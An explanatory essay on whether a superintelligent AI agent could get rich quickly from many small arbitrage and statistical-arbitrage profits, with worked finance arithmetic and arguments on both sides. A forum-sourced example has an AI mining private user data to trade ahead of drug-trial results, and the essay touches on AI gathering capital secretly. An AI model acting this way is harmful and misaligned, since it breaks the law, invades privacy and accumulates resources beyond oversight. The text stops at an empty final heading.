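# Whether a superintelligent agent could get rich quickly from many small arbitrage profits

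## What arbitrage is and what the question asks

Arbitrage means buying something at one price and selling the same thing, or its exact equivalent, at a higher price. In the strict sense, the profit carries no risk because the trader can see both prices before starting. Banks, trading firms and individuals look for such gaps in the markets for currencies, shares and cryptocurrencies. Most of the gaps they find are tiny and disappear within seconds. Traders also use the word more loosely for strategies that place large numbers of small bets, which can lose individually but make money on average.

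People who write about advanced AI often claim that a superintelligent agent could get rich through arbitrage. Such an agent is an AI that plans and acts on its own and is far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task, though not all-knowing. They argue that it could watch every market at once, take a small profit from each of thousands of mispricings and reinvest the proceeds. Sceptics answer that the agent's own trades would use up the opportunities, or that competition, physical delay and unpredictability leave little profit to take. Both sides rely on facts about how markets work, and a trade among three currencies illustrates several of them.

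### A riskless profit in three currencies

Banks quote exchange rates as two prices. A quote of 1.4085/1.4086 dollars for a euro means that the bank buys euros at $1.4085 and sells them at $1.4086. The lower price is the bid, the higher is the ask, and the difference between them is the spread.

Fenn, Howison and colleagues (2008), in *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market*, work through a case in which a trader starts with €10 million:

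1. Sell the euros at 1.2065 dollars each, for $12,065,000.
2. Sell the dollars at 115.72 yen each, for ¥1,396,161,800.
3. Buy euros at 139.60 yen each, for €10,001,159.

The trader ends up back in euros with a profit of €1,159, a little over one basis point (a hundredth of a percent) of the sum traded. If the last price had been 139.62 yen instead of 139.60, the round trip would have lost €274. A loss is normal, because the trader gets the worse side of a spread at each of the three steps. In the October 2005 prices that Fenn and colleagues obtained from the bank HSBC, a euro traded around the triangle typically came back as between 0.9999 and 1 euro.

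Exceptions occurred more than 10,000 times in four weeks for each group of currencies, but 94% of them offered less than one basis point, and 60% lasted a second or less. They also became rarer as electronic trading spread. Between comparable weeks in 2003 and 2005, the number in the yen triangle fell from 4,220 to 2,963. *Ethereum as a Relative Asset-Pricing Problem Across Numeraires* (2026) cites later research that found a similar decline in cryptocurrencies.

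The arbitrage is not strictly riskless, because the profit depends on all three trades going through. If two succeed but the third price moves before the last trade is made, the trader holds one currency and owes another. Getting out of that position costs about 1.5 to 2 basis points, several times the average gain. Assuming a loss of 1.5 basis points per failure, Fenn and colleagues calculated that a trader in the yen triangle had to complete 80% of attempts to break even.

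### How an exchange fills an order

The example also assumed that somebody would take the whole €10 million at the quoted prices. If buyers at the second step want only $10 million, the trader has to start with €8.29 million, and the profit shrinks in proportion. Every quoted price applies to a limited quantity. Most modern exchanges record both in an order book, which lists standing offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival.

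*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka, 2010) shows how this works with a snapshot of the order book for Microsoft shares. The best bid was $24.062 and the best ask $24.069. (Nasdaq has since moved to whole cents, but the mechanism is the same.) If an order arrives to buy 2,000 shares at no more than $24.08, it takes 1,000 shares at $24.069, 500 at $24.07 and 200 at $24.08. It stops there because the next seller wants $24.09. The buyer now has 1,700 shares, and the order for the other 300 stays in the book as the new best bid, at $24.08.

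The buyer paid an average of $24.0706 per share, barely above the first price. But the best ask is now 2.1 cents higher than before the order, so anyone who wants more shares must pay about nine basis points extra. Traders call this movement price impact. It limits a strategy's capacity, which is the amount of money it can trade before price impact removes the profit on any further trades.

The order in this example was a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept. A market order has no such limit, so it would have traded immediately with whatever orders were in the book, including the shares at $24.09. A trader who uses a limit order gives up that certainty of trading in exchange for control over the price, because a limit order that finds no match waits in the book and may never trade. Exchanges often charge more for orders that trade immediately, and some pay a rebate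 for orders that wait, since other traders need waiting orders to trade against.

Kearns and colleagues point out that a trader with a short-lived advantage, such as a prediction of the price one second ahead, cannot wait for someone to take the other side. The trader has to cross the spread to get in and cross it again to get out. In the Microsoft snapshot, buying a share and immediately selling it costs 0.7 cents, or about three basis points. At that spread, a trader who uses market orders cannot profit from a forecast that the price will rise by two basis points, even if the forecast is correct.

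### Many small bets

Strict arbitrage needs two prices for equivalent things. Statistical arbitrage makes do with things that usually move together. Avellaneda and Lee (2008), in *Statistical Arbitrage in the U.S. Equities Market*, describe the idea as making many bets with positive expected returns and letting the wins and losses average out. Its ancestor is pairs trading. Take two similar companies, say the oil firms Exxon Mobil and ConocoPhillips, with share prices P and Q, and write

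ln(Pₜ/P₀) = αt + β ln(Qₜ/Q₀) + Xₜ

Here β measures how strongly P moves with Q, α is a slow drift that is often small enough to ignore, and X is whatever remains. If X tends to return to its average, an unusually low X suggests that P is cheap relative to Q. The trader buys one dollar of P and sells short β dollars of Q (borrows the shares and sells them, to buy them back later). If oil shares as a whole fall, the loss on P and the gain on Q roughly cancel. The trader is betting that the gap will close, but it may not, because one company may really have become worth less.

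The usual measure of such a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, the yearly return above the riskless rate divided by the yearly volatility (standard deviation) of that return. Gundersen (2022), in *The Sharpe Ratio*, converts a daily ratio into a yearly one by multiplying it by √252, where 252 is the approximate number of trading days in a year. If the days are independent, expected gains grow 252-fold over the year while volatility grows only by a factor of √252, or about 16. For example, a strategy that gains 0.05% on an average day, with a daily volatility of 0.5%, has a daily ratio of 0.1 and a yearly ratio of about 1.6. The same arithmetic applies to bets placed at the same time and is the main attraction of placing many of them, though it fails to the extent that the bets all lose together.

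The ratio also indicates how long it takes to tell skill from luck. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of years gives the t-statistic, which statisticians usually want to be at least 2 before they believe in an effect. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach 2.

Avellaneda and Lee tested their strategies on past US share prices, assuming a cost of five basis points per trade, or ten for a round trip (opening and closing a position). One version, which compared each share with market-wide statistical factors, had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.44 over 1997–2007, but only 0.9 over the last five of those years. The five-point charge is still customary. *Attention Factors for Statistical Arbitrage* (2025), which replaces the fixed trading rule with a neural network, uses the same figure and adds one basis point for selling short. On these assumptions, a share-trading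 strategy needs an edge (expected profit before costs, as a share of the trade's value) of more than ten basis points per round trip to make money.

A strategy with a high Sharpe ratio can still have a low return. Traders usually raise the return with leverage, which means borrowing to hold positions larger than their own capital. The ratio suits this practice because Sharpe's original version, as CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* explains, assumed that the trader finances the investment by borrowing at the riskless rate. At that rate, five-fold leverage raises excess return from four percentage points to twenty and volatility from 4% to 20%, so the ratio stays at 1. But if the positions then fall 20% in value, the trader loses all of their own capital.

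### Prices that nobody can exploit

Most attempts to beat the market fail, and the efficient market hypothesis is the standard explanation. Malkiel's entry in The New Palgrave (1987), a dictionary of economics, defines a market as efficient with respect to some information if revealing that information to everyone would not change prices. Nobody can then make an economic profit by trading on it. The same share price can be efficient with respect to last year's accounts but inefficient with respect to a merger that three people know about.

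The word "efficient" misleads people into thinking that economists consider market prices wise or fair. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares prefer to call the efficient market hypothesis the "inexploitable prices hypothesis". An inexploitable price may be badly wrong, but not in a way that a given trader can predict and profit from, though a better forecaster might. In a housing bubble, for example, plenty of people may see that a house costs too much, but nobody can sell a house short, so they can't profit from their opinion and it does little to bring the price down.

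When traders can act on what they know, their trades move the price until there is no more profit to make from that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that nobody in finance has heard of Super Mario and that Nintendo shares cost a dollar. The first fund to learn about Super Mario rushes to buy, and its buying raises the price. One piece of knowledge is therefore worth a limited sum, however clever the trader who has it.

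Taken literally, though, the hypothesis undermines itself, as Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Research costs money. If prices already reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody would recover that cost, so nobody would do any research, and prices would stop reflecting what it could uncover. Research would then become profitable again.

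Their model makes this exact. The return on a risky asset has two parts, one that a trader can discover by paying a cost c and one that nobody can know in advance. Traders who do not pay can still learn something by watching the price, since the purchases of those who did pay push it around. Random changes in the supply of the asset blur that signal. As more traders pay, the price gives more away and the advantage of having paid shrinks, until the two groups do equally well. The model settles there, at what they call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". If ρ is the correlation between the price and the discoverable part of the return, then

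1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where a is the traders' aversion to risk and n is the variance of the discoverable part divided by that of the unknowable part. The left-hand side is the share of discoverable information that the price fails to carry. When research is cheap it comes to roughly 2ac/n, so halving the cost of research about halves the mispricing. Extra randomness in supply makes no difference to it, because it draws in just enough additional informed traders to cancel its effect.

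So some mispricing must exist, and it persists because finding it is expensive. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis (2000)*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, gives a weaker version of the hypothesis that allows for this expense. In this version, which goes back to Jensen in 1978, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it brings in. Today's mispricings are about as large as today's traders need to cover their costs, so a superintelligent agent with much lower costs could profit where they cannot. Once cheap research becomes widespread, the model predicts smaller mispricings for everyone. The model is little help for the period in between, because it assumes many small traders and no dominant one.

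### Profit, rate, total and time

"Could it get rich quickly?" combines several questions with different answers: whether the agent makes any profit after fees and the cost of running it, what rate of return it earns on its capital, how many dollars it makes in total, and how soon it makes them.

Cryptocurrency data show how much the second and third can differ. In *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) searched nearly six years of trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, for a trade similar to the currency triangle. A trader who wants to turn bitcoin into ether sometimes gets more ether by going through a third coin, such as dogecoin. They found 402 million likely cases, with a total profit after estimated fees of $31.2 million, or about eight cents per case.

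Imagine one agent that won every one of those trades. It would have made about $5.4 million a year. The typical trade tied up only a few hundred dollars for a fraction of a second, so $1 million of capital might well have been enough, and the return on it would have exceeded 500% a year. That is a spectacular rate and a modest fortune. Reinvesting the profits would not have helped, because there were no more such trades to put them into. (The search counted only the likeliest cases, so the true total is probably higher, though the conclusion would survive a several-fold increase.)

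Time depends on the rate and on where the agent starts. At a constant daily return r, growing from W₀ to W takes ln(W/W₀) / ln(1 + r) trading days. For a target of $1 billion:

| Starting capital | 0.1% a day | 1% a day | 10% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 55 years | 5.5 years | 7 months |
| $1 million | 27 years | 2.8 years | 3.5 months |
| $100 million | 9 years | 11 months | 5 weeks |

The left-hand column already amounts to a return of 29% a year, which most professional investors would be very happy with. If "quickly" means days, the agent needs extreme returns. To reach a billion dollars in ten trading days, it would have to gain 26% every day starting from $100 million, or nearly quadruple its money every day starting from $1,000. If "quickly" means months, it needs either returns like those in the right-hand column or a large initial stake. If it means years, the claim is much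 easier to believe but less remarkable, since some human trading firms have grown very rich at that pace.

Starting to day trade with a small account has become easier. Until June 2026, frequent day traders in the United States who used borrowed money had to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. FINRA (2026), which regulates US brokers, has abolished that minimum. Charles Schwab's *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum* (2026) explains that under the new rules an eligible account needs only a little over $2,000, and each broker sets how much the customer may borrow during the day.

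Small and large stakes face different obstacles, however. An agent with $2,000 can trade without moving prices much, but it has to double its money many times to get rich. An agent with $1 billion can already trade on a large scale, but it needs opportunities big enough to matter. All those Binance trades together would have returned more than 500% a year on $1 million, but only about half a percent a year on $1 billion.

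## The case that the gains would be fast and large

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI and business, argued in a short post in March 2026 that financial markets would be "almost by definition" the simplest place to turn a superhuman AI into money quickly. He argued that the first lab to build one would therefore keep quiet about it for as long as it could, which "beats charging for API access" (renting the model out to other companies' software). gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret for Financial Market* (2026) quotes the post and adds that the first public sign of such an AI might be a fund that keeps beating the market for no obvious reason.

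Mollick doesn't say which definition he means, but his reasoning is probably that a share price reflects what well-informed traders believe, so an AI that is better than all of them at reading accounts, following the news and guessing what other people will do should notice when they are wrong. It would need only an account and some money to profit from that insight, and it could trade within seconds, whereas in most businesses it would first need customers, staff and perhaps a factory.

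That argument only partly supports the claim. An AI could trade better than every human and still earn little if most price movements come from events that nobody could have foreseen. The prediction of secrecy also assumes that trading would earn more than selling access, and that other traders would adapt if they knew. This prediction makes the claim hard to test, because Mollick would expect outsiders to see nothing.

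The labs' actions so far are weak evidence either way. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience that he had no idea how the company would make money. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Brian Merchant writes in a report for the AI Now Institute that Altman meant it. OpenAI ended up selling software and API access. Google DeepMind looked into trading, and press reports in 2025 described exploratory talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, but the project ended. Neither lab had a superhuman AI at the time, so Mollick could fairly reply that his prediction did not yet apply to them.

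In his essay *The Awakening Marketplace*, Tim Tyler considers which practical problem is most likely to produce the first superintelligence, and one of his candidates is the "super trader". Traders can measure their success clearly in money, and deciding where to invest it takes a broad understanding of the world. Traders who miss opportunities lose out to competitors, and the potential profits attract funding for more research. Tyler also remarks that a superintelligence may want to get rich quickly, and points to James Simons, the founder of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies. Simons earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007, essentially by trading with computers.

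The 2007 figure alone is about 90 times the profit that Nemmi and colleagues found in nearly six years of three-coin trades on Binance, so predicting prices can evidently earn far more than strict arbitrage. Tyler's essay is better evidence that the gains would be large than that they would be fast, because Simons had been trading for decades by 2007 and Tyler expects a network of machines spread across many countries to take over from human traders gradually.

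### Being right slightly more than half the time

The best-known argument for small edges also comes from Renaissance. Robert Mercer, its former co-head, said that the firm was right 50.75% of the time and that "you can make billions that way". *Win rate* (Sabella, 2025) quotes the remark from a book about the firm's Medallion fund.

The arithmetic bears him out, on some assumptions. Suppose each bet wins or loses one dollar and wins with probability 0.5075. The average gain is 0.5075 − 0.4925, or 1.5 cents, and the standard deviation is almost exactly a dollar. A single bet is therefore nearly pure luck. But if a trader makes N such bets in a year and the results are independent, the average gains add up to 0.015N dollars, while the standard deviation grows only to √N dollars. Dividing one by the other gives

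Sharpe ratio = 0.015 √N

With 10,000 bets a year, about 40 per trading day, the ratio is 1.5, and the trader loses money in roughly one year in fifteen. With a million bets a year, about 4,000 per trading day, the ratio is 15, and the trader would still lose money on about one day in six but would almost never have a losing month.

The win rate alone doesn't determine profit, since wins and losses may differ in size. Some trend-following strategies lose more often than they win and still make money, because the wins are bigger. Trading costs matter even more. Avellaneda and Lee assumed a cost of ten basis points per round trip. At that cost, a trader who is right 50.75% of the time before costs needs the price to move more than 6.7% in either direction to make money, because the average gain before costs is only 1.5% of the move, and 1.5% of 6.7% is ten basis points. Most large companies'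 shares rarely move that far in a day. A trader who holds positions for minutes must either pay far less than ten basis points or be right far more often. The formula works only if 50.75% is the win rate after costs and wins and losses are about equal in size.

### Bets that lose together

Independence is the more fragile assumption. If the average correlation between any two of the year's bets is r, the variance of the total is no longer N but N + N(N − 1)r, since every pair of bets now contributes. The ratio becomes

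Sharpe ratio = 0.015 √N / √(1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this approaches 0.015/√r and never exceeds it. The limits are surprisingly low:

| Bets a year | r = 0 | r = 0.000001 | r = 0.0001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 15 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| No limit | no limit | 15 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.0001 between every pair of bets cuts the ratio of the trader with a million bets from 15 to 1.5, the same as 10,000 independent bets would give. A correlation that small is far too weak to notice between any two bets.

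An average correlation of 0.0001 over a whole year is easier to achieve than it sounds, though, because bets made in March have little to do with bets made in October. If each bet lasts a day, and only bets made on the same day are correlated, then only about one pair in 252 is correlated, and a yearly average of 0.0001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.025 within the day. If bets last an hour instead, and the correlation within the hour is again 0.025, the limit rises from 1.5 to about 3.8. This is probably the best argument for trading fast, since spreading bets over more separate periods helps more than adding bets within the same period. But prices move less in an hour than in a day, so the same trading costs take up a larger share of the potential gain on each bet.

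A superintelligent agent could also lower the correlation between its bets by hedging, as in the pairs trade between Exxon Mobil and ConocoPhillips, where the gains and losses from a fall in oil shares roughly cancel out. It might find common influences that human traders miss and hedge those too. It would have more trouble hedging against its own mistakes, because if a million bets depend on one flawed belief, many of them will go wrong at the same time.

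### How fast the winnings could compound

A Sharpe ratio can also tell a trader how fast to expect their money to grow. John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much to bet when the odds are favourable. Say that a portfolio earns μ a year above the riskless rate, with volatility σ, and that the trader holds f dollars of it for every dollar of their own. In log terms, their wealth then grows faster than cash by

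fμ − f²σ²/2

a year. The second term appears because losses hurt compounding more than equal gains help it: a trader who loses 20% and then gains 20% is down 4%. It also grows with the square of f, so borrowing more helps at first and then does harm. The best choice is f = μ/σ², which gives

fastest growth = μ²/(2σ²) = S²/2

where S is the Sharpe ratio. For the even-money bets above, the rule is to stake 1.5% of one's capital on each, and each adds about 0.011% to long-run growth.

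Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, applies this "speed limit" to a real fund. Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund run by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, reported a return of 439% for the first half of 2026. Six days later it sold a large part of its shares to the trading firm Citadel at forced-sale prices. Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, assumes very generously that the fund could earn 40% a year above cash with 50% volatility. The Sharpe ratio is then 0.8, the leverage that maximizes growth is 1.6 times, and growth is 0.32 a year in log terms, or 17% in six months. A lucky fund could earn more than that, but a 439% half-year would happen less than once in a century. Brown concludes that the fund was lucky and had bet too much.

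For the argument about AI, the interesting thing is how quickly the limit rises. Growth depends on the square of the ratio, so a fund with a ratio of 2.6 could expect 439% in an ordinary half-year. Starting from $1 million and betting optimally, and ignoring interest, a trader would typically do as follows:

| Sharpe ratio | Growth in one year | Time to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 14 years |
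| 1.5 | 3.1-fold | 6 years |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 90-fold | 18 months |
| 5 | about 270,000-fold | 7 months |
| 15 | about 10⁴⁹-fold | 3 weeks |

With Mercer's win rate and a million independent bets, a trader would thus become a billionaire in three weeks. The formula breaks down by the last row, which gives more money than there is in the world. It assumes that the trader can always bet the same fraction of their wealth at the same odds, however rich they become, and so ignores price impact. The table is a guide to early growth, when the bets are still small.

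An agent that trades often can correct mistakes in the size of its bets sooner. At twice the optimal size, the two terms in Kelly's formula cancel and long-run growth falls to zero. Betting more than that leads to ruin, even though every bet has good odds. An agent that wins 50.75% of its bets but believes it wins 51.5% will bet exactly twice the optimal amount. It would need roughly 18,000 independent bets to tell those two win rates apart with reasonable confidence, which takes almost two years at 40 bets a day but less than a week at 4,000.

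Today's models don't seem to have this skill. Elm Wealth (2026), an investment firm, had leading AI models play a trading game as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor. Claude and ChatGPT made money, but the firm judged that the AIs had taken far too much risk. A superintelligent agent ought to do better because the rule is simple, though it would still have to estimate its edge correctly.

### Two percent a day

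Few people have put a number on the claim. One commenter, in a forum discussion about what an advanced AI could achieve, suggested that a capable AI could perhaps make 2% a day by combining many sources of information and anticipating what other traders will do.

A return of 2% a day multiplies the starting sum by 147 over 252 trading days, and turns $10,000 into about $32 billion after three years. In log terms the growth is about 5 a year, and setting S²/2 equal to 5 gives a Sharpe ratio S of roughly 3.2. That is more than double the 1.44 that Avellaneda and Lee found in their tests on past prices, but not outlandish. Reaching it with a win rate of 50.75% takes about 44,000 independent bets a year, or 176 a day, which a computer could easily place.

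The hard part is finding bets that are independent enough. For the ratio to reach 3.2, the average correlation between the bets has to stay below about 0.00002. If each bet lasts a day, that allows a correlation of about 0.006 among bets made on the same day. Returns would also vary much more than "2% a day" suggests. An agent that bets for the fastest growth at this ratio has a daily volatility of 20% and loses at least a tenth of its money on about one day in four. Halving its bets would preserve three quarters of the growth, so an agent that bets this cautiously would need a ratio of about 3.6 to average the same 2%. Gaining close to 2% every single day would take a far higher ratio.

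In the last five trading days of the third year, the agent would have to make about $3 billion, more than Simons earned in all of 2007. The first person to reply to the commenter accepted that an AI could earn such returns on a relatively small account but doubted that it could sustain them on a large one. That seems about right as a reading of the arithmetic, which doesn't rule out 2% a day on $10,000 but gives no reason to expect the same rate on $10 billion.

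The agent might do better to look for bigger edges than for more small ones. Long-run growth rises in proportion to the number of bets but roughly with the square of the edge on each, so an even-money bet that wins 75% of the time adds as much as more than 1,100 bets that win 50.75% of the time. In an example from the same forum discussion, an AI with access to the data that Google or Facebook holds could work out who is taking part in a drug trial and how they are doing, then trade before the company announces the result. This would probably break several laws, but it shows why intelligence might matter more than speed. Human traders leave a lot of information unused because nobody has the time to put it together.

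### An analyst who can be copied

Even a tip about a drug trial is worth only a limited sum, but people who expect large gains argue that the agent can keep finding other mispricings. A hedge fund that wants to do twice as much research has to hire and train more analysts, which takes time. An AI can run more copies of itself as soon as it has the hardware, and the copies need not be cleverer than the original. Two funds with ten employees each are no more intelligent than one such fund, but together they can research twice as many companies and might well make twice as much money. Human rivals would struggle to imitate the agent's methods, so the mispricings could last until machines of similar ability did most of the trading. By then, on this view, the agent itself might account for a large share of that trading.

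If each copy finds the same number of new, independent bets, doubling the copies doubles N. This raises the Sharpe ratio by only a factor of √2, but the growth rate depends on the square of that ratio, so it doubles. The time needed to reach any given fortune then halves. An agent that would need six years with 100 copies would need a little over seven months with 1,000, as long as the bets remained too small to move prices.

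The gain from running more copies depends on whether the second hundred find opportunities that the first hundred missed. Analysts at different funds often disagree because they have different training, contacts and prejudices. Copies of one model that read the same data may all choose the same trade, which would make the position larger without adding an independent bet.

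## The case that gains would be capped or small

Sceptics about AI trading profits hold two positions, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to the other. Some accept that a superintelligent agent could multiply a small account very quickly, but expect its growth to stall once it has taken most of the available profit. Others doubt that it would earn much at all.

### A limited sum in each mispricing

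The argument for a cap, which the Nintendo example illustrated, is that taking the money "uses up the value latent in the mispricing", as *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* puts it.

A reader of the online short story *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over the World* suggested that an AI could make 2% a day. Another reader replied that the stock market has "exhaustible gradients", meaning that the agent uses up a profit opportunity by trading on it. In this reader's example, a drug company's shares cost $10, and the agent has worked out that they will be worth $20 when the company publishes its trial results, but only a limited number of shares are for sale between those two prices.

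Suppose sellers offer five million shares at prices spread evenly between $10 and $20, and the agent buys the cheapest first.

| Agent's capital | Amount it can usefully invest | Profit | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $0.98 million | 98% |
| $10 million | $10 million | $8.3 million | 83% |
| $75 million | $75 million | $25 million | 33% |
| $1 billion | $75 million | $25 million | 2.5% |

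The same discovery nearly doubles a small account but hardly affects a large one, because once the agent has bought all five million shares, at an average of $15, more capital earns it nothing. Buying options on the shares would add some profit, but the firms that sell options usually buy shares to protect themselves, which also pushes up the price. The reader concluded that successful hedge funds are "victims of their own success".

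### Whether the agent can keep finding more

A defender of the 2% figure replied that the agent and its copies can move on to other companies. Forty discoveries like this one would bring in $1 billion. This answers the claim that one exhausted mispricing stops the agent, but it doesn't show that there are forty more. The sceptical reader answered that the agent has to find shares whose price other people will soon move in a predictable direction, and that most prices move by chance or in patterns that no algorithm can find, but conceded that the agent might sometimes cause the correction itself. Some hedge funds look for companies in financial trouble, bet against their shares and then publish their findings. An AI could probably do this extremely well.

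There is also a theoretical reason to expect many undiscovered patterns. Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, compares the number of possible trading rules with the computing power available to test them. One simple kind of rule looks at whether a price rose or fell on each of the last few days and then either buys or stays out. With three days there are eight possible histories, and so 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. With five days there are more than four billion rules, and with ten days the number has 309 digits.

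A computer can test any one of these rules in a single pass through the data, but finding a good one may take impossibly long. The search would be feasible if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe P does not equal NP, though the question is still open. If they are right, Maymin argues, traders will always leave some patterns undiscovered, and will leave more of them as price records grow longer and more detailed. Whoever finds one can profit from it until it becomes widely known. Maymin cites earlier research in which patterns weakened after publication, which the finite-pool argument would also predict.

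Searching rules this simple is easier than their number makes it look, because a computer can just tally what usually followed each history. The lack of data is a bigger obstacle. A century of daily prices contains only about 25 examples of each ten-day history, far too few to detect a small edge. Many of the undiscovered patterns may therefore be impossible for any trader to distinguish from luck.

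New mispricings keep appearing because news arrives and people make mistakes, so the cap limits the agent's income more than its total wealth. Suppose an agent starts with $1 million and doubles its money every month until its profit reaches $100 million a month, the most that the market offers. It would pass $1 billion after 16 months, compared with 10 months without the cap. Reaching $10 billion would take almost nine years, compared with 14 months without the cap. Someone who accepts a cap of this size could still agree that the agent gets rich quickly, if $1 billion counts as rich.

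### Inexploitable for whom?

One trader may be able to exploit a price that another cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relative efficiency. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines two forms of it in its entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*.

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you on a given subject if you cannot predict whether its estimates are too high or too low, even when they are badly wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. For an ordinary chess player, Magnus Carlsen comes close to this standard. If he makes a move that looks bad, the sensible reaction is to check what you have missed. The chess program Stockfish, however, can find better moves than Carlsen's.

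Most investors can't predict large companies' share prices better than the market does, just as an ordinary chess player can't outplay Magnus Carlsen. According to Arbital, anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% monthly changes in those prices is mistaken, but that is little evidence about what a much better forecaster could do.

*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) states the idea mathematically. It defines a market as efficient with respect to certain resources, such as memory or computing time, if no strategy that uses only those resources can make a profit. A market might then be efficient for a day trader but not for a hedge fund with powerful computers.

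Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that for any length of memory, there is a market in which a trader with that much memory can't profit but a trader who remembers one step more can. In the simplest case of the proof, independent coin tosses decide whether a price goes up or down on the first two days. On the third day, it goes up if the first two moves were in the same direction and down if they were not. The cycle then repeats with new tosses. A trader who remembers only the previous day's move can't profit, because the price is equally likely to rise or fall after either move. A trader who remembers two days can bet every day that the rule will hold, and will be right on every third day and half the time on the others, or two times in three overall.

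Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that, in some markets, a trader with a longer memory can make more money after a less capable trader has traded than it could have before. In one of their examples, a price repeatedly moves by −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 and +2. A trader who remembers two days learns that a fall followed by a rise usually precedes another fall. In their model, a correct bet shrinks the move by one and an incorrect bet enlarges it by one. The trader predicts all the small moves correctly, which eliminates them, but bets on a fall before the +2, which becomes a +3. Less capable traders may replace some of the profits that a superintelligent agent takes.

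*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) is a newer version that covers the type of computer as well as its memory. It shows that a message can look random to a simple machine but be meaningful to a more powerful one. It also proves that processing customers' orders in the systems large brokers use to route them is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every problem of that kind efficiently. Extra computing power might therefore reveal patterns that look like noise to today's traders, while other parts of the market might remain too complicated even for a superintelligent agent. These proofs establish what can exist, but not how many profitable patterns real markets contain.

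Yudkowsky and Soares leave open the possibility that an AI could make a lot of money from trading. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that someone who usually knew substantially better than the market could make "a stupendous amount of money stupendously quickly". Since nobody does so, they infer that almost nobody knows much better than the market about most shares. People do beat it occasionally. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years from an investment in Bank of America, and some of Yudkowsky and Soares's friends profited from predicting how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

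They leave open whether a superintelligent agent would meet that condition. They also point out that even very advanced aliens couldn't work out the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Next week's share prices may be just as hard to work out, or they may be more like the outcome of a chess game, which a better mind can influence and foresee. They don't estimate how much money the agent could make before its own trades corrected the prices.

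### Why the gains might be small from the start

The more pessimistic sceptics first point out that the agent would compete with firms that have spent decades and a great deal of money looking for the same profits. Competition is fiercest in high-frequency trading, in which programs hold positions for seconds or less. Firms try to reduce latency, the delay between an event and their order's arrival at the exchange, by renting space for their computers next to the exchange's own and sending data by radio. A forum commenter argued that an AI couldn't earn anything there without buying the same facilities. Greater intelligence wouldn't shorten the time a signal needs to travel from a distant data centre.

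More than half of the currency opportunities that Fenn and colleagues found lasted a second or less, and a large AI model may need longer than that to reason about a trade. Instead of reasoning about each one, it could write a small, fast program to do the trading and improve that program in the background. It could also pay for the equipment once it had some money. Slow reasoning is therefore a strong objection if the agent has $10,000 and wants to start with high-frequency trading, but a much weaker one if it has $100 million, and it hardly affects trades that last for days.

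The same commenter argued that an AI could not buy up the world economy through high-frequency trading. The commenter guessed that an AI with the whole business to itself would make only a billion or two dollars a year, roughly a thousandth of a percent of the world's output. That would still make an agent rich, but it would first have to drive out every existing firm.

At longer horizons the agent would need less equipment but would have to forecast better than professional investors, and a correct forecast isn't always enough. A comment on *The EMH Aten't Dead*, an online essay about market efficiency, cites a 1990 paper by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann on "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to a share's value. Their beliefs change unpredictably, so a share that is too cheap may get cheaper before it recovers. That risk deters rational traders from betting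 against them. A highly leveraged agent could go bankrupt even if it was right about what the share was worth.

Small, steady profits can also hide the risk of a large loss. Arbital compares consistently making money from a simple strategy of selling options to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". A strategy that each day has a 99% chance of gaining $1 and a 1% chance of losing $99 earns nothing on average, but it has a 37% chance of going 100 days without a loss. An agent that searched past prices for frequent small gains would find many strategies like this and would have to distinguish them from profitable ones.

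Finally, slightly weaker AIs may take many of the profits before a superintelligent agent exists. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge*, an essay about investing in an economy transformed by AI, predicts that profitable mispricings will become even rarer as powerful AI enters the stock market. A CFA Institute research paper suggests that algorithmic trading could make prices absorb new information much faster. This objection is weak if one lab suddenly gets far ahead and keeps quiet about it, as Mollick expects.

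### Trading as a source of starting capital

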